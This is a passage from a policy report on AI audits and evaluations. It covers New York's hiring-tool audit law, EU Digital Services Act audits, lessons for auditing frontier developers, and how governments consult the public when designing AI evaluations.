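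The metric also ignores age and disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they may also exclude data from particular periods if they disclose this. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool identifies good workers, so a tool that chose applicants at random would score very well.

### The missing audits

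Nobody keeps a list of employers that use these tools, so compliance is hard to measure. In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers looked for the audits as a job seeker would. They began with 568 employers, including companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates, leading internship providers, and employers that had already posted an audit. They removed those based far from New York and drew a random sample of 391 from the rest. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes each.

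The researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Only 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city had posted an audit. The rate among all employers may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included some they knew had complied.

Wright and colleagues could not say that any of the employers without a posted audit had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might be hiding a bad result. They call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that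 answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, whereas auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool but did not publish the audit. Employers with the worst results have the most reason to withhold them, because a continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a much larger discrimination lawsuit.

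A longer search found more audits, but coverage was still low. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant tracking software, although the law would not cover all such software. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the evidence needed to see whether a tool had improved.

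### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

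The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditor's independence or the data behind the results. The department had taken the 32 names from the academic researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had found the companies through their posted audits, so the review could not catch employers that had posted nothing.

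The department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than answer complaints. This is a weak defence when most complaints get lost and the absence of an audit proves nothing. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complained, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

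Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes an agency with more money, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who learned an aggressive approach at the Federal Trade Commission. It is too early to tell how much of the agency's effort will go into policing hiring tools. More inspectors would help with employers that publish poor audits, but an employer could still argue that the law doesn't cover its tool because the tool merely assists a human recruiter.

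### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU avoided the problem of null compliance. The European Commission designates each platform or search engine that reaches about 10% of the EU's population, so it is clear which services need an audit. The company hires and pays the auditor. According to the legal text in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommend fixes unless the opinion is positive. The company must publish the report.

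Deloitte's *Spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* counts 19 services in the first round, with 178 obligations to check. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. The percentages are shares of the audit opinions on individual obligations.

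| Opinion | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The figures for each round add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The second round also included four services audited for the first time. In that round, 19 of 23 services still received a negative overall opinion.

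Comparisons between services are even less reliable. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round but the highest share of negative opinions of any service in the second. This may be partly because its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion for every obligation in the article. X and Facebook were both under several Commission investigations in the second round. X's auditor gave it a negative overall opinion because of the investigations, while Facebook's auditor gave no overall opinion.

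Auditors found the most failures where the duty was concrete. For example, when someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them its decision and how to challenge it. In the second round, 43% of audit reports gave a negative opinion on this duty.

### How auditors handled vague duties

The most important duties are much vaguer. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors, public health or elections. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain what the law required before judging whether a company had complied. Instead, EY's report on Facebook copied the law's wording as the audit criteria and added the company's own definitions where it could. For the requirement to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, EY used Facebook's definition of 72 hours. Under its contract,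 EY would not give legal interpretations.

This approach can miss a failure that an ordinary user would notice. The law requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The auditor did not mention that, according to campaigners, Facebook and Instagram offered one but didn't keep the setting after a user chose it.

Most auditors checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing systemic risks, but not whether it had identified the right ones. EY also said its report on YouTube gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms, because algorithms may not work as intended. Holznagel points out that this possibility is a reason to test the algorithms.

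*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem partly to the auditors' methods. The first-round auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard with roots in financial auditing. They inspected records, interviewed managers, watched staff carry out procedures and sometimes repeated the procedures themselves. These methods work for an accounting system that does the same thing every day, but less well for a recommendation algorithm that responds differently to each user.

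Documents about such an algorithm can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the explanations TikTok gives users for its recommendations. For accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok explained 34% of the videos by saying that the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor who checked only that every video had an explanation would have passed TikTok. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. A simulated 14-year-old could reveal whether a platform targets advertisements at minors, whatever its policy says. But the results can depend on how the auditor sets up the accounts and how long each session lasts.

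The Commission's rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but give little guidance on how much an auditor needs. Stricter rules would make audits easier to compare, but might prevent auditors from adapting their tests to different platforms.

### X's change of auditor

When the Commission was already investigating a platform, most auditors gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook for this reason. An association of large audit firms had advised its members to do this in many cases, because the Commission might have evidence that they had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. These omissions left the public without an independent opinion on the duties that most worried the regulator. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in Article 37.

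FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, gave opinions despite the Commission's investigation and was the only auditor to give negative ones on managing systemic risk. For example, X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data but couldn't produce the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation as one reason. It then hired BDO, a member of the association, and BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

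Of the 19 services in the first round, only two changed auditors, and one of them had the harshest findings on systemic risk. That doesn't prove it wanted a more lenient auditor, since AliExpress changed too and some other EU laws require companies to rotate auditors. But the Gujarat experiment showed how easily auditors become less candid when the client can replace them, and nothing in Article 37 prevents this.

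### The latest round

Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026, and some were still missing at the start of December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, find that most companies now measure how well they protect children against guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. This gives auditors a benchmark that the company did not write. But companies don't always act on clear findings. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive them to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

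The risk assessments also show why auditors need to examine the substance of what companies write. X is under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot Grok allegedly made of people without their consent. In its assessment, X accepts that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as something people make elsewhere and then post on X. A purely procedural audit could confirm that X had assessed the risk without checking whether it had adequately considered images made by Grok.

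Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. OpenAI, a frontier developer, will therefore need annual audits of its duties under the Act, although these cover risks from the service rather than everything its models can do.

### The argument that early rounds build capacity

Defenders of both laws can reasonably say that the first audits in a new field will be poor, and that companies and auditors learn by doing them. Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but think it has made some employers measure what their hiring tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools might reduce bias from algorithms, but it won't reduce discrimination if the human recruiters are more biased than the tools were.

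KPMG reports that, in the EU, companies' methods for assessing risk have matured and auditors' negative opinions on recommendation systems disappeared in the second round of audits. Even the weak first reports made public how companies interpret the law. They revealed, for example, that Facebook starts suspending users for illegal posts only after seven violations in a year, and that the first suspension lasts only 24 hours.

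Audit opinions can improve because companies comply better or because auditors become more lenient. KPMG's comparison can't separate the two explanations, and KPMG is one of the main auditors. X's record on individual duties improved after it replaced the auditor that had criticised it. Someone would have to repeat a sample of the audits to find out how much of the improvement in opinions is real.

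### Lessons for frontier developers

Illinois has mostly avoided New York's worst mistake, because its law defines the companies it covers by computing power and revenue, not by how they say they use a tool. But it has repeated the EU's mistake by having auditors check a developer against the developer's own safety framework, much as EY used Facebook's definition of "timely". The Commission's guidelines on minors suggest that the regulator could fix this by publishing benchmarks as it learns what good practice looks like, without having to settle every standard before the first audit.

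Frontier auditors will also have to decide what to do during an official investigation. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, several authorities might investigate the developer at once, and an auditor who followed the accounting firms' practice would say nothing about the safeguards that had failed. A law can prevent this by requiring the auditor to reach a conclusion from the evidence it has seen. It can also require a new auditor to state whether the company has dealt with the previous auditor's findings, so that the company can't hide earlier criticism by changing auditors.

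New York's experience with unpublished audits is also relevant to frontier developers. A developer that publishes a damning report may give evidence to people who want to sue it, so it has a reason to redact heavily or to prefer an auditor who writes vaguely. Sending the full report directly to a regulator would help if the regulator has staff who can find the 17 problems and not just the one.

Other parts of the New York law don't transfer to frontier AI. A hiring tool makes thousands of similar decisions, so an auditor can calculate a ratio from the results. Catastrophes are too rare for that, and a year without one is weak evidence about the risk. Local Law 144 also relies on job seekers to read the audits and avoid unfair employers. This barely works for hiring, and it can't work for people harmed by a cyberattack, because they never chose the model that carried it out. New York's auditors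 often had trouble getting data because the law regulates employers, while software vendors hold the data. Frontier laws regulate the developer, so this should be less of a problem.

The case for patience is also weaker for frontier AI. If an early audit misses bias in a hiring tool, some people will be unfairly rejected, but the employer can fix the tool once a later audit finds the fault. If an early audit misses a model's ability to help with a biological attack, someone may use that ability before anyone can correct the mistake. Developers and auditors could do some of their learning in trial audits before 2028. Mistakes in those audits would matter less because nobody would yet be relying on the results as proof of compliance.

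## Government duties to consult the public on evaluations

Experts can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task, but expertise alone can't determine which harms to test for or how much risk is acceptable. Under New York's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act, companies and their auditors decided many such questions themselves because the laws were vague. A participation mandate gives other people a chance to influence these decisions by legally requiring a government body or company to seek the views of the public or of affected people. Affected people are those whose lives an AI system touches, whether or not they use it. Few mandates mention AI evaluations, so the public's rights mostly depend on general rules about how governments make decisions.

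### Forms of participation

| Form | Who may speak | When | Must officials answer? | Remedy if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment | Anyone | Usually after officials have written a draft | Yes for most binding US federal regulations, no for guidance | A court can cancel a regulation |
| Required working group | People the agency invites, within any categories the law sets | During drafting | Only if the law requires it | Little, unless the agency never convenes the group |
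| Seat on an advisory body | Appointed members | Throughout | Usually no | Little, beyond disputes over membership and closed meetings |
| Duty to consult affected people | Those the decision affects, or organisations that represent them | Before the decision | Depends on the law | Ranges from nothing to cancellation of the decision |
| Citizens' panel | Residents chosen by lottery | Often before officials write a draft | Only where a law requires it | Mostly political pressure |

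Open comment has the clearest rules. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to issue a binding regulation normally has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and explain its final choice. Courts can overturn the regulation if the agency doesn't respond to significant comments. But the Act exempts guidance and policy statements from these requirements, and nearly everything the US government has published on how to test AI models is guidance.

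A right to comment is of little use if it comes too late or if people don't know what they are commenting on. Since a 1985 case about school closures in London, English courts have required officials to consult while a proposal is still at a formative stage, give people enough information and time to respond intelligently, and consider the responses conscientiously. The same conditions apply when a public body consults voluntarily.

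Duties to consult affected people differ most in their strength. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples about decisions that may harm their rights. In 2018 a federal court cancelled the approval of the Trans Mountain pipeline expansion, partly because officials had mostly recorded First Nations' concerns instead of discussing what could be done about them. No AI law imposes a comparable duty to consult affected people.

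Citizens' panels rarely have a basis in law, but a 2019 decree in the German-speaking part of Belgium set up a permanent system of panels chosen by lottery. The parliament there has to debate a panel's recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. A similar duty would suit questions such as which harms a chatbot test should cover, since officials could still overrule the panel but would have to explain why in public.

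### Arnstein's ladder

Officials can call almost anything participation, so it helps to ask how much power the participants have. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen involvement in programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, proposed a scale with eight rungs in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the lowest two, "manipulation" and "therapy", officials use meetings to win people's support or to correct their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called degrees of tokenism. In placation, people without power can advise, often through a few seats on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people real power.

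Suppose a government is writing a test for chatbots that talk to people in crisis. Publishing the test informs the public, and inviting comments on a draft consults them. Giving one patients' group a seat on a committee of twelve is placation. In a partnership, the patients' groups and the officials would have to agree on the list of harms before testing began. Under delegated power, the groups could set the pass mark themselves, and under citizen control they would run the evaluation with their own budget.

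Arnstein's ladder helps identify consultations that can't change anything, but a higher rung isn't always better. Few people would want a randomly chosen panel to design a test of whether a model can help make a virus, but a panel could decide how much risk is tolerable or whether the public should see the results. Arnstein also acknowledged that neither officials nor citizens are a uniform group. This matters for AI because the same process often gives developers much more influence than everyone else.

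### SB 813's working groups

California's SB 813 contains one of the few participation mandates that apply directly to AI evaluation. It directs the Government Operations Agency, which will designate the state's independent verification organisations, to convene working groups "to solicit stakeholder input". According to the statute's text, reproduced by GovBuddy, the groups will help identify standards and write and revise the agency's procedures and criteria. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

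Everyone else has a weaker claim to be consulted, because the agency must consult only "as appropriate with any of the following". Of the nine entries on that list, consumer, labour and civil society organisations share one, while companies that develop AI, companies that use it, auditors and the verification organisations each have their own. The wording probably allows the agency to consult several industry groups and no consumer group. The agency could also invite consumer groups into the working groups, because the two required categories are a minimum.

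There is a reasonable case for requiring the working groups to include engineers from rival companies, since they know how the systems work and each has an interest in blocking a standard that favours a competitor. But rivals also share an interest in standards that are lenient and cheap to meet. The safety experts are supposed to counter this, although SB 813 doesn't define an AI safety expert or stop the agency from choosing one who works for a developer. It has detailed requirements on auditors' conflicts of interest but none for members of the working groups.

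The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, so legislators can compare them with the final criteria. But the law sets no date for the report and doesn't require the agency to explain why it rejected a recommendation.

California's general law on regulations may give the public more say than SB 813 does. It normally requires a state agency to publish a proposed regulation, take comments for at least 45 days and answer each objection in writing, and courts can strike down rules adopted without this procedure. SB 813 contains no exemption from that law, which would apply if the agency's criteria count as regulations. That seems likely for rules that every applicant must satisfy. If so, a tenants' group with no seat in a working group could still force the agency to answer an objection, though only after the engineers and experts had shaped the draft.

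### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

The process that produced the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which contains the promise to use outside evaluators, had nearly 1,000 participants, according to PPC Land (2026). Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, and participants could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version followed in July 2025.

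The participants did not have equal influence. The AI Act lets the AI Office invite developers and national regulators to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The official reason was that they would have to carry out the Code's commitments, which is fair but incomplete. A voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign, so they had bargaining power that consumer groups and other participants lacked.

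An early draft of the Code included large-scale discrimination among the main risks that every signatory would assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider, despite objections from civil society groups. Under the final Code, signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers judge whether discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights are serious enough to qualify as systemic too.

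This may be the right priority for a code about the most powerful models, since other EU laws already deal with discrimination. The chairs didn't have to answer each comment, so the public can't easily tell whether the better argument or the more powerful party prevailed. For most participants, the process was therefore consultation in Arnstein's sense.

The European Commission also held an open consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models, inviting developers, businesses that build on their models, civil society, academics and public authorities to comment by 22 May 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, but they explain how the Commission will interpret the law.

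Two permanent bodies have since joined the system. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the members of a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum on 1 June. The panel has 60 experts, who will give opinions on systemic risks and evaluation methods, among other things. Industry, small companies, academia and civil society have seats on the forum. Only the panel can issue the formal warning that may lead the AI Office to evaluate a model. The forum can publish an annual report and give advice, which the Commission doesn't have to follow.

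### The 2026 consultation on the EU's evaluation rules

On 12 March 2026 the Commission published draft rules for evaluating general-purpose models, and anyone could comment until 9 April. The AI Act had already fixed the Commission's basic powers. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) acknowledged that there was little room for substantive change and kept its comments narrow.

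Two of the more detailed responses disagreed about the Commission's proposed access to models. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the access "clearly disproportionate" and wanted stronger procedural rights for developers. Uuk (2026) wrote *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute supported the broad access but wanted evaluators to be more independent and the public to learn the results. The table compares the draft and the requests with the final text of 20 July.

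| Subject | March draft | Request | July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a developer to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Developers' objections to an expert | No procedure | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | Developers may submit "reasoned observations" |
| Experts' conflicts of interest | No duty to declare them | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | Each expert must make a declaration |
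| Experts who lose their independence | No procedure for removal | Uuk: the Commission must remove them | The Commission may remove them |
| Logs of the evaluators' activity | The Commission may order developers to "disable and remove" logging | CCIA Europe: delete this power | The Commission may order developers to disable logging |
| Access equal to that of employees | Included | CCIA Europe: prefer ordinary query access | Included |
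| Published findings | No duty | Uuk: a redacted summary of each evaluation | No duty |
| Evidence from civil society | No procedure | Uuk: a formal way to submit it | No procedure |

The developers gained some procedural protection. They got half the minimum extra time CCIA Europe had wanted, and the Commission may now invite them to propose a secure way to share real-time data. But they lost on the powers that matter most to an evaluation. CCIA Europe had argued that switching off logs would conflict with a developer's duty to keep its model secure, and that a controlled testing environment could protect the evaluators' secrets instead. The Commission kept the power to have logs switched off despite this serious objection. As in the draft, it may use this power only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

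CCIA Europe objected that the Commission could reopen a closed case "at any time". The final text omits those words, but it lists the reasons for reopening a case only as examples, so the Commission still has wide discretion.

The rules on experts also became stricter. According to PPC Land, the draft required the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over the previous 12 months. The final text changes this to "at least" 12 months and adds earlier work for the Commission itself. Uuk had also wanted to ban experts from joining an AI provider for 12 months after an evaluation, in case they wrote a favourable assessment to get a job, but the Commission didn't include this.

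The requests to publish findings and to let civil society submit evidence both failed. Uuk argued that without published findings, journalists, civil society and the European Parliament couldn't judge whether the Commission was enforcing the law properly. The proposal on evidence had a precedent in EU competition law, which already lets interested third parties submit observations. Under the final rules, a developer gets at least three weeks and 50 pages to answer preliminary findings. A business that builds on the developer's model and files a complaint can give its views before the Commission drops the case. A charity with evidence that the model harms teenagers has no formal role. It can write to the AI Office, but the office doesn't have to reply.

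Changes that match a request don't prove that the request caused them. The preamble to the European Commission's final rules doesn't mention the consultation and refers only to the opinion of a committee of member states. The Commission could have shown what the consultation achieved by publishing a short table of the main comments and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

### Comments on NIST and CAISI guidance

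In the United States, the public can comment on evaluation methods mainly through NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2024 NIST published draft guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. After comments from more than 70 experts, it issued a second draft in January 2025 with more detail on evaluations and on openly available models, and asked for comments again. In January 2026 CAISI published draft practices for benchmark evaluations of language models and took comments until the end of March.

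Publishing two drafts with a comment period after each is good practice, because commenters can see what changed and object again. But NIST does this by choice, and because the guidance is voluntary, someone whose comment is ignored can't ask a court to cancel it. The subject also limits who responds. A document about sampling error and test settings will attract developers, evaluators and academics, while a person who lost a job offer because of a biased model probably won't know it exists. That person would have more to contribute on what a benchmark should measure, but an agency has usually skipped that question by the time it publishes a draft on how to run the benchmark well.

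Comments on voluntary guidance may have legal effects later. SB 813 requires California's agency to consider existing standards from government bodies when it writes its criteria for auditors. A recommendation that NIST adopts in its guidance could therefore end up in those criteria, and a litigant could tell a California court that an audit followed them.

### The unpublished White House framework

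The White House's framework for reviewing frontier models before release involved the public far less. It is separate from the September accord on hiring auditors. President Trump ordered officials to create it on 2 June 2026, and the text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The order has two parts that matter here:

- Officials must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
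- Officials must design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, companies can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they choose those partners together with the government.

The order has no public comment stage and states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. So developers were partners in the design from the start, while the public was not even informed.

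Officials met the deadline of 1 August. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had given feedback on a draft of the framework, and that the White House said it was talking to "many more" companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies were among those at a meeting about the framework on 4 August, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Everyone else has had to rely on leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, companies would have to limit their own employees' access to the model and log who uses it.

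The secrecy is a practical problem as well as a democratic one. Semafor reports industry concern that companies outside the meetings may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Fortune (2026) describes similar complaints from smaller laboratories, which don't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are. The framework is voluntary, but a company may not feel free to refuse. According to Forlini, the government used export controls in June to take two of Anthropic's models off the market until the company improved their security.

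In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and CDT led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted to see the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own AI laws. They also asked for more transparency in how the framework is developed, but not for a formal comment period or a public role in choosing the tests.

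### The reasons for secrecy

The White House at first gave little explanation for not publishing the framework. In August an official told reporters that it was unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". More detailed reasons came out only because Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on 1 September after requesting the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Protect Democracy also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the framework had (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

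The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the government's letter, reports that officials found 30 records with a total of 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that they refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The records fall into three groups:

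- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a law that protects shared cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government identified on the framework's legal authority. It withheld the draft as confidential advice.
- The other 28 records are messages that tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The government says that the names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

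Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking benchmarks, developers could train on them and criminals could learn which abilities it doesn't test. A list of organisations with early access to a dangerous model would help anyone who wanted to steal it. These reasons don't apply to basic facts such as what a company must provide, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it. The EU's published rules cover access to weights, logging and the choice of experts without revealing any test questions.

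The claim about the framework itself is also hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. The national security exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. Officials may have classified the document after August, which the rules allow under strict conditions, or they may have classified only part of it. The protection for internal advice is also weaker for an adopted policy than for a draft. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

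Even if Protect Democracy wins, the Freedom of Information Act can only make the government release documents, not consult anyone about what they contain. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who can see it. People can't comment usefully on a test without knowing whom it applies to, so the government would have to publish the framework before any real consultation.

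### Duties on agencies that use AI

Governments also buy and use AI, for example to detect benefit fraud or assess visa applications, and some have to consult people about these systems. In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for federal agencies in memo M-24-10. If a system could affect people's rights, the agency had to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about its design, development and use. It also had to use their feedback in its decisions. The memo suggested methods such as public hearings, requests for comment and watching people try the system. This went further than most AI rules because it named the people at risk and covered the design stage, when their views could still change what the agency tested.

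An agency's chief AI officer could waive the duty for a particular system, and people whom an agency failed to consult had no clear way to enforce the memo in court. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025, only months after the December 2024 deadline for agencies to comply.

The new memo, M-25-21, still requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. It also keeps the practice of seeking feedback, but now from "end users and the public" instead of affected communities. The end user of a government system is often an official. If a caseworker uses software to flag suspicious benefit claims, the caseworker is the end user, and a claimant who loses their income is only a member of the public. The agency could therefore survey its caseworkers and publish a general request for comment without speaking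 to any claimants.

Canada relies more on disclosure and expert review. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. Before using a system to make or support decisions about people, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties. From the second level up, the department needs a review by outside experts, such as those at a university, a nonprofit or another part of government.

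The questionnaire asks which groups inside and outside government the department consulted. Consultation earns points towards a score for reducing risk, and a department that gets at least 80% of the available points can lower the system's impact score by 15%. A raw score of 60 would drop to 51, which may be enough to move the system down a level. But the department can reach 80% through other precautions, and the score doesn't depend on whether it acted on what people said. People affected by a decision have a right to an explanation and to be told how to challenge it, so they have more power after the decision than while the department is choosing how to test the system.

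### Environmental impact assessment

Several researchers have drawn on environmental law to propose stronger duties to consult the public. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, AI Now Institute, 2018) proposed that public agencies publish an assessment of each automated system before using it. The public could then comment, outside researchers could examine the system, and people could go to court if the agency didn't deal with their concerns.

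The model is the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. In its traditional form, an agency that planned a project such as a motorway followed these steps:

1. It announced the project and asked the public which effects and alternatives it should study, a stage called scoping.
2. It studied them and published a draft statement.
3. It took comments for at least 45 days.
4. It published a final statement that responded to the comments, and then its decision.

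Opponents could sue if the agency ignored an important effect. Scoping is the most useful part of the process for AI evaluation because people can speak before anyone has chosen what to measure. Residents might ask the agency to study noise near a school, just as job applicants might ask an evaluator to check how a hiring tool treats career gaps.

The law is purely procedural, however. An agency that has honestly described the damage may go ahead anyway, so the public has no power beyond being consulted. Full statements also took an average of about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, far longer than a frontier model stays current. A government could avoid this delay by consulting every year or two on a standard set of tests instead of on each model. American protections have weakened since the proposal. In 2025 the White House withdrew the regulations that set common rules for all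 agencies, and the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' judgement about what to study.

### The FDA's patient representatives

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a model for involving affected people in technical decisions. It recruits patients and carers, screens them for conflicts of interest, and has them advise its staff or sit on the committees that review new treatments. They can comment on a trial's endpoints, the outcomes used to judge whether a treatment has worked. Doctors may want to measure how far a patient can walk in six minutes, while patients may care more about whether they can dress themselves, and a drug can succeed on one measure but fail on the other.

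AI evaluations involve similar choices. A developer might count how often a chatbot refuses to discuss methods of suicide. Someone who has been suicidal might say that an abrupt refusal made things worse, and that the test should measure whether the chatbot keeps the person talking and leads them to help. People can understand the difference between these tests without knowing how a language model works.

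The FDA's patient representatives only give advice, which Arnstein's ladder of participation classes as placation. The agency can overrule a whole committee. In 2020, none of its outside advisers on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab voted to accept the one successful trial as the primary evidence that it worked, but the FDA approved the drug the following year. However, a 2016 law requires the agency to publish a brief statement on any patient experience data it reviewed when it approves a drug. An AI regulator could publish a similar statement on the views of affected people at little cost.

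The model works best when the people affected, the equivalent of patients, are easy to identify. A regulator could find and recruit job applicants, benefit claimants or teenagers who use chatbots. But anyone could be a victim of an AI-assisted biological attack, and nobody has experience of one to draw on. For such risks, a panel of residents chosen by lottery would give better advice on what level of danger is acceptable, and specialists would design the tests.

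## Methods for turning public input into tests

A patient might tell a regulator that a chatbot's abrupt refusal made a crisis worse. To use this report in an evaluation, someone has to decide whether to test for the harm, define an abrupt refusal, write messages that might provoke one, and judge the model's answers. Someone also has to weigh the result against results for other harms, decide what score is good enough, and interpret the score. Most projects involve the public in only some of these steps. Researchers do the rest, and they can unintentionally lose or change what people said.

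Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, identify five parts of an evaluation that public involvement can improve. Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) summarises the five parts:

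- Equipoise: people who disagree, or don't know what to do, commit to a shared process and accept the outcome. For example, a developer and a suicide-prevention charity could agree on the test cases and the scoring before anyone runs the test, so that neither can easily dismiss the result.
- Measurement: the public helps check that a test measures the right thing. A hospital that uses falling costs as a sign of better health may not notice that patients have stopped coming.
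- Explanation: people help work out why a system behaves as it does.
- Inference: people help researchers spot when a pattern in the data reflects bias in how someone collected it.
- Interpretation: affected people help decide what the findings mean.

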